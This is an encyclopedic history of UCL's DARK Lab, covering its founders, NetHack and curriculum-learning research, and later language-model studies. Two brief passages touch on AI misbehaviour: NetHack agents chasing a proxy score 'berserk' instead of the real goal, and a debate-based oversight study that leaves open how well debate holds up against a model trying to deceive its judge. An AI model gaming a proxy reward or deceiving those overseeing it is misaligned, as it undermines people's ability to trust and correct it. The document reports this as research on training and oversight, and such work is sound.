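# The UCL DARK Lab: its founding, leaders and growth, from 2019 to its merger into BOLD in 2026

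## The founders and the start of the lab at UCL, to 2021

The Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab was an artificial intelligence research group at University College London (UCL). Tim Rocktäschel led it, with Edward Grefenstette as honorary professor, and both also had jobs in industry. The group began with reinforcement learning in games, moved on to language models, and in 2026 became part of the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which Jakob Foerster leads from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026).

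Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and observes the result, sometimes for thousands of steps. Occasionally it receives a number, called the reward. Training uses these rewards, rather than examples of correct moves, to make actions that led to more total reward more likely. A chess program, for example, might get a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, so training has to determine which of its forty moves contributed to the result.

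A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable, without stopping at a fixed goal. Biological evolution is the usual example. A screen of random static is not open-ended because, although it is always new, there is nothing in it to learn. A single maze is learnable, but it is not open-ended either because it stops being new once an agent has solved it.

Grefenstette held honorary titles at UCL, which universities give to people whose main employer is elsewhere. Rocktäschel held an ordinary lectureship there alongside his job in industry.

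### Two routes from language to reinforcement learning

Rocktäschel studied computer science at the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, where he wrote a diploma thesis on extracting proteins and molecular events from biomedical texts. He moved to UCL in September 2013 for a doctorate under Sebastian Riedel. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, he gives the topic as combining representation learning with logic for language processing.

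Representation learning turns words or facts into lists of numbers, so that similar things get similar lists. Logic programs work with exact symbols and rules, so a program with a rule about parents cannot apply it to the word "mother" until somebody writes down that a mother is a parent. A neural network may learn that connection from data, but it has trouble chaining several facts into a conclusion. Rocktäschel wanted both abilities in one system. In 2017 he spoke at Oxford, DeepMind and Google on what he called end-to-end differentiable proving, in which a program proves statements from a store of facts, much as a logic program does, but matches symbols by the similarity of their number lists and so can learn from examples.

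He finished his doctorate in April 2017. According to TWIML's *Dungeons, Dragons, and Deep Reinforcement Learning with Tim Rocktäschel*, he had become disillusioned with the static data sets of language research and tired of "chasing scores on a leaderboard", and open-source work from DeepMind and OpenAI drew him to reinforcement learning. He worked in this field as a postdoctoral researcher in Shimon Whiteson's group at Oxford from May 2017 to August 2018. He also held a junior research fellowship at Jesus College and taught functional programming at Hertford College.

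Rocktäschel kept some of his earlier research interests when he changed fields. In his University of Oxford staff profile from those years, *Tim Rocktäschel*, he still listed logic and language processing among his subjects, and he wanted models that could generalise from few examples "by incorporating various forms of prior knowledge".

In August 2018 he became a lecturer (the British equivalent of an assistant professor) at UCL and a research scientist at the London office of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the research laboratory of the company now called Meta. From 2019 to 2022 he also ran a UCL course on statistical natural language processing that he had helped to design. FAIR made him a manager and head of its reinforcement learning team in September 2021, and UCL made him an associate professor that October.

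His two posts put him on both sides of a divide between industry and academia that he complained about in public. In Weights & Biases' *Tim & Heinrich — Democraticizing Reinforcement Learning Research*, he said that many of the interesting results in reinforcement learning came from companies with a great deal of computing power, and that academics had no practical way to reproduce them.

Grefenstette took a degree in physics and philosophy at Sheffield, did graduate work in mathematical logic at St Andrews, and went to Oxford in 2008 for a master's degree in computer science that led to a doctorate. He stayed on as a junior research fellow at Somerville College and lectured at Hertford, where Rocktäschel later taught.

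With Karl Moritz Hermann, Phil Blunsom and Nando de Freitas he then founded Dark Blue Labs, a start-up with the goal, as the University of Oxford described it, of making natural languages understandable by computers. Grefenstette was its chief technology officer, though not for long. Google DeepMind recruited all four founders in October 2014, and he and Hermann joined it full-time. (Dark blue is Oxford's colour. Neither man's biography connects the company's name with that of the later lab.)

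At DeepMind he worked on a problem close to the one in Rocktäschel's doctorate. Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as egrefen, he recalled trying to make neural networks emulate discrete structures so that they would process information more like an algorithm. He named *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* as one of the papers from that period, and said he would love to find time to return to such work. The two men also overlapped at DeepMind when Rocktäschel was an intern there, from May to September 2015.

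Grefenstette left DeepMind in November 2018 and joined FAIR in January 2019. The months come from AI Tool Guru's *Edward Grefenstette*, a directory entry and a weak source, but his own biography gives the jobs in the same order. At FAIR he also led work on reinforcement learning. An undated profile from his time there, DeepAI's *Edward Grefenstette*, lists him as an honorary associate professor at UCL, and by December 2022 he was an honorary professor. It is unclear when UCL first gave him a title. If the directory's dates are right, the future leaders of the lab were colleagues at Facebook from the start of 2019, and one of them had a lectureship that let him take on students.

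### The name

"Deciding" and "acting" describe any reinforcement learning agent. The two men's careers help explain the more specific phrase, "reasoning with knowledge". Both had spent years trying to get neural networks to use facts and rules, which most reinforcement learning at the time did not use.

Rocktäschel made this complaint himself in April 2021, in *Knowledge Intensive Reinforcement Learning*, a talk to the language-processing group at Stanford (Rocktäschel, 2021). He argued that research in the field had concentrated on environments that an agent can approach *tabula rasa*, with no outside knowledge. A person who meets a locked door in a game already knows what keys are for, but an agent that starts from nothing has to discover the connection by chance, perhaps after thousands of failures.

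His example was NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game that he and colleagues had turned into a research environment. Human players often need years to win it for the first time, and they generally look things up in a wiki. He saw no reason why an agent should not do the same. Rocktäschel closed the talk with recent work on agents that draw on large collections of text, which he thought might let them learn from far less experience. He came close to saying that the lab's name sums up its leaders' combined interests, though that reading is still an inference.

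### The UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence

DARK belonged to the UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence, part of the university's Department of Computer Science. The centre's offices are on the first floor of 90 High Holborn in central London, and Rocktäschel used the same street address.

The centre opened on 10 September, most probably in 2019. Cisco, one of the founding partners, gives the day and month in its article *The UCL AI Centre* but not the year. The other partners were DeepMind and Adobe, so the centre had close ties to industry from the start, and a lecturer who also worked for Facebook was not unusual there. Its director at the launch was David Barber, whose research, according to MIT Technology Review's *David Barber*, is on probabilistic modelling and reasoning.

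The centre housed several research groups. ELLIS's *London*, an early description written for a European network of AI laboratories, lists three: one for computer vision, one for computational statistics and machine learning, and the Machine Reading Group, which built systems to extract information from text. Rocktäschel had done his doctorate in the Machine Reading Group. The description does not mention DARK, which would be consistent with the group not yet having a name, but it is undated, so this is weak evidence.

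Membership of the centre gave the small group an address, neighbours in related fields and a supply of doctoral students. The centre has links with a publicly funded doctoral training programme in Foundational AI, and three of the students Rocktäschel took on in 2020 and 2021 came through it. Facebook's own doctoral programme supported Minqi Jiang, Rocktäschel's first PhD student at UCL.

In his CV, Rocktäschel dates his lectureship at the centre from August 2018, before the centre had opened. People routinely use later names for earlier years, which makes the start of the lab itself hard to date.

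### When the lab began

The members page of the UCL DARK Lab's website, ucldark.com, lists people from 2019, although the lab's start is usually dated to 2020 or 2021. It lists Joe Stacey, Isaac Kamlish and Artem Yurlov as master's students in 2019, Yuchen Zhu as a master's student from 2019 to 2020, and Jiang as a doctoral student from 2019 to 2023. Rocktäschel's CV gives the same dates for Jiang. Three more doctoral students joined in 2020.

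There was a group in 2019 in the sense that Rocktäschel, then a lecturer, had students working with him. The members page does not show that anyone called it DARK at the time. The surviving copy also lists students who arrived in 2025, and whoever maintained it may have included everyone Rocktäschel had ever supervised at UCL.

The name is harder to date, because no founding announcement from UCL or the lab has been found. The code repository for the lab's website, *ucl-dark.github.io*, shows no creation date.

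Three of Rocktäschel's biographies from 2021 do not mention DARK. The first accompanied the podcast in which he talked about computing power, Gradient Dissent's *Facebook AI Research’s Tim & Heinrich on democratizing reinforcement learning research* (2021), released on 3 March. It names Whiteson's lab at Oxford, but the only UCL groups it lists for Rocktäschel are the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the Natural Language Processing group. The other two biographies, for a talk at Stanford in April and one at Queen Mary University of London in June, are identical, so they count as one piece of evidence. In a later biography, from his time at Google DeepMind, Rocktäschel called himself DARK's principal investigator, the usual term for the head of a research group.

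His students used the name too. Matthew Jackson, whom the lab listed as a 2021 master's student, described himself as a former member of the "UCL DARK Lab" on his Oxford page, WhiRL's *Matthew Jackson*. Kirk, one of the doctoral students who started in 2020, introduced himself on a personal page as a PhD student at the lab under both Rocktäschel and Grefenstette. The first publication he listed there is a survey dated 18 November 2021, so the page cannot be older than that and is probably not much newer.

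The evidence supports the view that supervision began in 2019 and that the name came into use between 2020 and about the end of 2021. The name more likely dates from 2021, given how Rocktäschel was describing himself that spring. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Jackson was writing afterwards and a speaker's biography can go unrevised for a year.

### The stated aim

The UCL DARK Lab's website described it as a reinforcement learning group that studied complex, open-ended environments with "a constant stream of novel observations without reliable reward functions". The earliest dated copy of that sentence is from 2024, so it may not be the original wording, but the idea was there by 2021. In the biography for his Queen Mary talk, *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Rocktäschel (2021) described his subject as open-ended environments that call for "intrinsically motivated agents capable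 of transferring commonsense, world and domain knowledge".

The demand for novelty was a criticism of the standard test beds. For years researchers had tested their agents on Atari games, which start the same way every time. An agent can do well in such a game by memorising a sequence of actions, so a good score does not show whether it could handle a new situation. An agent that keeps receiving new observations cannot rely on memorised actions.

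In a long game, the only reward that matches the goal is the one for winning, which a beginner never gets. Researchers therefore reward something more frequent, such as scoring points, and the agent learns to collect points. Rocktäschel told TWIML that when the points in NetHack came from killing monsters and descending through the dungeon, the agent went "completely berserk", attacking everything and rushing downwards without building up the strength it would need later. This raised its score without bringing it any closer to being able to win.

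Intrinsic motivation is one possible way to get an agent to try things when it has no trustworthy reward. The agent is rewarded for, say, reaching a place it has not seen before or learning something about how its world works, whether or not this brings it any points. The lab also expected its agents to deal with outside knowledge and natural language, which the founders had worked on before, and with hard exploration problems, in which an agent must take a long series of actions that bring no reward on their own before it succeeds.

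According to the lab, agents in such environments would often have to create their own curricula. A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks chosen to suit what the learner can already do. A teacher who knows the goal can plan this sequence in advance, but an open-ended environment has no final goal, so the learning process itself has to determine the next task.

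## Research on games and generated environments, 2019 to 2022

Games suited the group because an agent can lose a million times with little consequence, and other researchers can run the same test. The lab was also interested in environments that keep producing new situations, which narrowed the choice. Atari games run fairly quickly but repeat themselves, while Minecraft has plenty of variety but runs slowly.

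Heinrich Küttler, Rocktäschel and colleagues released the NetHack Learning Environment in 2020 to provide an environment that was both varied and fast. To show why variety mattered, they pointed to Go-Explore, then the best method for the notoriously hard Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore memorises the actions that lead to a promising spot and explores from there, which works only if the game responds the same way every time. They also hoped the environment's speed would help laboratories without an industrial budget, a concern Rocktäschel had raised in interviews.

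The seven main papers in this area, published between 2020 and 2023, all have authors at both UCL and FAIR, and all except Prioritized Level Replay also have authors at Oxford. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and Jiang often listed both UCL and FAIR as affiliations, so the author lists do not show which employer each piece of work belonged to.

### NetHack as a test bed

NetHack is a 1987 game that draws its dungeon in text characters. To win, the player has to go down through more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, get out again and cross five very hard final levels to offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. Death is permanent, so a player whose character dies has to start again with a new character at the top of a new dungeon. Experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win, and other winners may need hundreds of thousands.

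Much of NetHack's difficulty comes from how its some 450 items and 580 kinds of monster interact. For example, the player must cross water to get past Medusa, whose gaze kills. Water rusts metal armour and wipes scrolls blank, and a kraken may drown the player. A can of grease can protect against all three, but a cursed can greases the player's hands instead, making the player drop their weapon. A towel removes the grease and works as a blindfold against Medusa.

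The program builds each dungeon from a number called a seed, and a new seed gives a new dungeon. To see whether this prevented memorising, the team trained agents on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 others. Agents trained on only a few seeds did well on those and badly on new ones. With 1,000 seeds or more the gap was small, which suggests that there were too many dungeons to memorise.

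NetHack's plain graphics make it fast. On a MacBook Pro, with an agent choosing actions at random, it ran at about 14,400 steps a second, compared with about 900 for Montezuma's Revenge and about 60 for a Minecraft environment.

The first agents trained for a billion steps each but still played poorly. They averaged 748 points as a monk, 573 as a valkyrie, 314 as a wizard and 11 as a tourist. Human winners score from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. An extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations raised the monk's average only to 780. The agents did learn some useful habits without instruction, such as kicking in locked doors and searching walls for hidden passages.

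The team would count the environment as solved only when an agent could win ten games in a row, with random characters and unseen dungeons. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future. In the meantime, they recommended comparing agents by score, although they knew an expert can win while deliberately keeping the score low.

### The NetHack Challenge

The group and its partners turned the environment into a public competition for NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants could train an agent or code a bot's rules and strategies by hand. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, counted 631 submissions over 144 days. The organisers rotated the starting character so that nobody could specialise in an easy one, and ran each final submission for 4,096 games.

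No entry came close to winning NetHack. Hand-written bots took the top three places, and the best had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural-network track. That entry was itself a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap between hand-written and neural agents at more than four times, probably because it leaves out the hybrid. Learned agents had still improved nearly fivefold on the 2020 baseline.

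The winning bot, AutoAscend, followed priorities its programmers had written. It explored until it noticed a monster, then fought, and switched to healing in an emergency. When hungry, it ate fresh corpses if it could and otherwise ate stored rations, and it prayed if it was about to faint. A learning agent has to find such routines for itself. Hambro and colleagues added that programmers could build their knowledge of NetHack into a bot, whereas it was unclear how best to give a learning agent the contents of the wiki. Rocktäschel had complained of the same problem in his Stanford talk.

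The score was a poor guide here too. Some teams kept weak characters on the first level of the dungeon. The characters were safe from the worst monsters there but often ran out of food. Other teams ended a game early once they had enough points.

Piterbarg and colleagues later recorded AutoAscend's games and trained neural networks to imitate them. Adding reinforcement learning produced the best fully neural agent at the time, but scaling up alone was not enough to match AutoAscend.

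The first known NetHack win by a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, came in 2026. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September, on its third attempt. It played a valkyrie, one of the easier characters, and could consult the game's source code. The 2020 test is stricter because it requires ten wins in a row with random characters. NetHack is also still used to test language models as part of *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for that purpose.

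### Smaller tasks from the same game

The full game of NetHack is too big for many experiments. An agent that dies on the third level may have explored badly, forgotten something or misused an item, and researchers cannot tell which from its score. Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues therefore made a kit for building small tasks out of NetHack's monsters, objects and rules (*MiniHack the Planet*, 2021).

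NetHack's developers describe its levels in a simple text format. MiniHack lets researchers create levels in that format or in Python. A few lines can define a small room crossed by two rivers of lava, water or ice, with two random monsters. In one example, the agent starts near the entrance of a labyrinth, with an apple at the labyrinth's centre and a minotaur close to the apple. The agent has to find a wand of death, use it on the minotaur and eat the apple. Researchers also choose which events earn a reward and which actions the agent may use.

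Researchers can change one thing at a time, so they can find the point at which a method stops working. All the standard methods the team tried solved a small version of a task called KeyRoom, but none solved the large version. In another task, the agent pushes boulders into a river to make a bridge. On the hardest version, with moving monsters and lava, the agents earned no reward.

### Prioritized Level Replay

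With MiniHack, a researcher still had to decide what an agent should practise. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) automated that choice. Training normally picks levels at random, so an agent spends much of its time on levels it has already mastered or cannot yet learn from. The method works without information about how hard each level is, as long as the generator can reproduce a level on request.

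It uses a quantity that many reinforcement learning agents calculate anyway. As the agent plays, it keeps estimating the value of its situation, meaning the total reward it expects from then on. After each step it can check the estimate:

error = reward + γ × (new value) − (old value)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent predicted 5 points, received 1 and now predicts 7 more, the error is about 3.

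The method then repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays a level, and training uses the game as usual.
2. The method scores the level by the average size of the prediction errors. It combines each error with the ones that follow it, and it ignores whether the result is positive or negative.
3. Before the next game, a weighted coin toss decides between a new level and a replay. In the main experiments, the chance of a replay was equal to the share of training levels that the agent had already seen.
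4. For a replay, the method draws one of the old levels at random, with some levels more likely than others. The agent plays it afresh, and the level gets a new score.

The probability of drawing each old level is

P = (1 − ρ)P_score + ρP_staleness

P_score is higher for levels with larger errors. P_staleness is higher for levels that the agent has not played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date because the agent has changed since. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of P_staleness.

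Suppose there are three old levels, A, B and C, ranked in that order by the size of their errors. Each has a weight of 1 divided by its rank, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives P_score. The agent has just played A and has not played C for some time. With ρ = 0.1, the results are:

| Level | Weight | P_score | P_staleness | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.491 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.273 | 0.25 | 0.270 |
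| C | 1/3 | 0.182 | 0.75 | 0.239 |

For C, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.182 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.239.

The main experiments raised each weight to the tenth power, which favoured the top-ranked levels much more strongly. In this example the probabilities would be about 0.899, 0.026 and 0.075, so C would overtake B only because it had waited longer. Without the staleness term, B and C would almost never get a new score. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), Jiang reported that the method helped only when it used both scores and staleness.

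Large errors are useful because they tend to occur on levels that the agent solves only some of the time, where practice should help most. Errors are small on levels that the agent has mastered and on levels far beyond its ability, because it correctly predicts that it will succeed on the former and fail on the latter.

Jiang and colleagues checked this on mazes whose difficulty they knew, without giving the method that information. Training did move towards harder mazes, although on one set this began only after about 4,000 updates. On that set, an agent with only 6,000 training levels did better on unseen mazes than one that drew at random from all roughly four billion possible levels.

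Their main test was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 100 they had not seen. If choosing training levels at random counts as 100%, Prioritized Level Replay averaged 128%. The previous best method, UCB-DrAC, which alters the images the agent sees during training, averaged a similar 130%. The two methods together reached 176%.

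The benefit varied widely between games. The average score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but stayed at 5.5 in Maze. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games.

### Regret, and why less training data helped

Prioritized Level Replay worked well, but no theory described what kind of agent it should eventually produce. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one based on regret in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. If the best possible score is 10 and the agent gets 4, its regret is 6. A maze with no route to the goal has a regret of 0, because a perfect player would fail too. Searching for levels with high regret therefore avoids the impossible mazes that a search for levels where the agent fails would choose.

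In the theory, training is a game between a student, which tries to score well, and a teacher, which picks the levels where the student's regret is highest. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The student then has a minimax-regret policy, which makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible. By this standard, an agent with regrets of 4, 4 and 4 on three levels is better than one with regrets of 1, 2 and 9, though both average 4.

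This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Training has to reach the equilibrium, and the authors did not prove that it will. The teacher also needs the true regret, which cannot be calculated without the best possible score. In practice they estimated it, for example as the agent's best score so far on a level minus its predicted score. They also warned that the agent should not be expected to succeed at new tasks that differ too much from the generator's levels.

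The theory led to a new version of the method that trains the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only to find out which are worth replaying. The original version also trained on the random levels, which can pull the agent towards doing well on typical levels at the expense of its worst ones. Jiang and colleagues proved that, at equilibrium, the original agent's worst-case regret could exceed the best achievable by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the upper and lower limits on scores and p is the share of training that uses replayed levels. If scores run from 0 to 1 and half of the training uses replays, this limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. If all of the training uses replays, it is 0.

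In experiments, the new version beat the original on unseen mazes. Both versions were also compared with PAIRED, an earlier method in which the teacher learns to design levels itself. With at most 250 million training steps, both beat PAIRED even after it had trained for 3 billion. In a racing game, agents practised on generated tracks and then drove on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. The new version again did better than the original, with half as much training data and half as many updates.

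### Editing useful levels

A method that only chooses among random levels depends on luck to find good ones. The more features a level can have, the less likely a random generator is to produce one that suits a skilled agent. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes new levels from old ones that were useful.

After the agent trains on a high-regret level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing a block in a maze. The agent plays the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL keeps the level if its estimated regret is high. The mazes start as empty rooms and become complicated over many rounds of edits. ACCEL relies on the assumption that a small edit usually changes regret only a little. This can fail in a maze, where one block may close the only route, but ACCEL should then estimate low regret and reject the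 level.

On mazes much larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the improved version of Prioritized Level Replay. Successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, a rule that works in any maze without loops. In another test, in which a simulated two-legged robot walked over rough ground, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as level replay. But it succeeded only 12% of the time on the most difficult terrain.

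*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to competitive two-player games by choosing the level and the opponent together, since a level that is easy against one opponent may be hard against another.

### Small worlds and imperfect measures

Researchers tested these training methods in small simulated worlds, mostly mazes, simple video games, race tracks and a two-dimensional walking course. The methods also require the ability to return to a chosen level at any time, which is often impossible outside a simulation. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel acknowledged this problem and gave the example of driving, where a completely faithful simulation would require solving the driving problem first.

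Prediction error is also only a proxy for what an agent can learn. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) had already used it to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again, but warned that it can be a poor estimate. For example, a level that gave out rewards by coin toss would keep producing large errors even though there was nothing to learn.

Estimates of regret have a similar problem. Another measure of how much an agent can learn from a level is s(1 − s), where s is the agent's success rate on that level. This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. *No Regrets* (2024) found that the usual estimates of regret correlate poorly with this measure, according to the summary in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). Choosing levels by s(1 − s) often gave better results.

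Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that this gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate outperformed the existing ones, and combining it with a new way of generating levels helped most in larger environments. Foerster, a co-author, had also worked on the 2021 paper.

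## The move to language models and LLM agents, 2022 to 2026

The lab's games research was largely about choosing what an agent should practise next. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argued in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that all of AI now faced the same problem. Researchers had become good at training large models, they wrote, and the main limit was now finding data worth training them on.

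Language models of the time learned from a fixed collection of text, mostly from the web. Any such collection leaves things out and goes out of date. The paper's main example is a virtual assistant that answers questions, buys products and hails cabs. If its developers trained it once on a fixed set of conversations, it would soon lack information about new products and events. They could retrain it on newer data, but they would still have to decide which data to collect.

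Reinforcement learning researchers take exploration more seriously, but their agents explore only inside a simulator. The paper classed even NetHack as static because the game's designers fixed in advance what can vary.

They proposed training in two loops. The inner loop trains on existing data and can favour the most useful examples, as Prioritized Level Replay did with game levels. The outer loop keeps searching for new data or simulator settings at the edge of what the learner can do.

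The paper offers an argument rather than experimental results, and its conclusion that general intelligence needs endless exploration follows partly from its definitions. It equates general intelligence with a system that keeps getting better at more tasks, which a learner cannot do if it runs out of new challenges. The harder practical problem is recognising useful data before using computing power on it.

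The UCL DARK Lab kept working on its earlier subjects as it took up language models. Its first major language-model study came out in October 2022, and the mix of papers on its news page changed gradually. Both papers it announced there in January 2023 were about reinforcement learning. One of the two from September 2023 was about language models, as were three of the six from February 2024. The other three covered the control of a simulated humanoid, planning for control, and football.

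### Implied meaning

In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could work out implicatures, which are meanings a speaker implies but does not state. For example, someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" is declining it. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2023.

The researchers used 600 short exchanges in which the reply implied yes or no. They wrote two versions of each that differed only in the last word, such as "which means no" and "which means yes", and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for the answer directly, because these models' probabilities were not available. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

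| Model | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.7% | 68.7% | – |
| Cohere base model | 58.5% | 65.1% | – |
| Cohere command model | 60.2% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| ChatGPT | 72.1% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% | 86.5% |

GPT-3 and the Cohere base model had learned only to predict text. The developers of the other three had trained them further on many tasks, with a separate instruction for each example. Models trained with one instruction per data set did little better than the base models.

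The two Cohere models are the best evidence that the separate instructions helped, because they were the same size and Cohere made the command model by training the base model further. But Cohere and OpenAI had not published their exact methods, so Ruis and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4 with some cases it otherwise kept getting wrong. In one, a person asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong in all six wordings of the test, but got five of them right when it reasoned first.

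Yes-or-no questions cover only a small part of implied meaning. If someone asks to borrow a stapler and is given an office key, the reply implies that they may borrow the stapler, that it is in the office and that the office is locked. But by 2023 GPT-4 had matched the average person on this test, so the low scores apply to older models and to models without the right kind of further training.

### The effects of human feedback

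Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained on these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

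Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured what each stage of training contributed. They used versions of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They trained one set of models to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They trained another set to follow instructions and tested it on unfamiliar ones, including some with several steps. GPT-4 judged the answers in place of people.

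RLHF outperformed supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar material, but it is less clear whether it also generalised better. Both methods lost about the same amount of quality when the models switched from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news. RLHF lost much less quality only on instructions with several steps, the hardest change in the study.

The team measured diversity using 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from supervised fine-tuning. RLHF summaries of different posts were also more alike, though by a smaller margin, which suggests that RLHF pushed the model towards a general style whatever it was summarising. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference.

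The training formula seemed to offer a way to recover some of the lost variety:

reward = (reward model's score) − β × (distance from the supervised model)

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved, and β sets how heavily it counts. The study used β = 0.05. A larger β should keep the model closer to the supervised model, whose answers are more varied, but when Kirk and colleagues raised it, quality and diversity both fell.

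The diversity result comes from summaries written by fairly small models. Early tests on instruction-following showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the diversity measures suit short texts and the answers were long. The authors suspected that some trade-off between quality and diversity is unavoidable, but that existing methods made it worse than necessary. Researchers have since tried training for both quality and diversity at once, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). They were still studying the problem in October 2026, when *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) appeared.

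### Debate

RLHF relies on people to tell which answer is better, which becomes difficult when the model can answer questions they can't. A 2018 proposal is to have two models argue for different answers while a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. This may make a false claim easier to spot, because an opponent is trying to expose it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

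| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap. Two 2022 studies that Khan and colleagues cite had found that shorter debates between people did not help with hard reading questions.

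The team also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating 16 arguments and having another model pick the most convincing. This made judges of debates more accurate, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. Judges who heard from only one adviser became less accurate, because no opponent rebutted persuasive arguments for the wrong answer.

Letting human judges ask questions during a debate did not improve their accuracy. When judges were wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

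The hidden story limits how far the result applies. The debaters had information that the judge lacked, but they were not necessarily better at reasoning, as a future model might be. The judge could also trust the marked quotations. Without them, a debater could have invented a story that supported its answer. Developers had already trained these models to be fairly honest, so the experiment does not show whether debate would work with a model that was trying to deceive.

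### The training documents behind an answer

A language model that solves a maths problem may have learned a method or seen the answer during training. It is hard to tell which, because the training data are too large to separate cleanly from the test questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that had affected particular answers.

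The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how its answer changed. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so they estimated the change with a formula:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, and f measures how probable the answer is under the model. The term ∇L shows how training on document x would change the parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts that change for the shape of the overall training objective, and ∇f shows how the change would affect the answer's probability. A score of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

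They applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. The team then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see whether they contained the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer found | Maths questions with the answer found |
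|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For maths, the influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. When the larger model had to find the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 questions included some that gave the method, in code or as an equation. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, as one would expect if a fact has to come from a document that contains it.

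The main weakness is the sample of 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which was a small part of the training data. The documents that mattered most for reasoning might have been elsewhere. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but they did not find those answers among the influential documents. They also left out the effects of later fine-tuning and tested only simple maths that the models could already do well.

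*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) applied a related idea to training. Researchers trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or maths, and this improved what the models learned afterwards. This result supports the view that practice with procedures is useful in itself, though the study did not test where the Cohere models got their answers.

### Searching for mistakes

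Meanwhile, the lab used its work on regret to find faults in agents that others had trained. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced the MADRID method in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* and tested it on TiZero, then the best system for a simulated eleven-a-side football game. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computer system.

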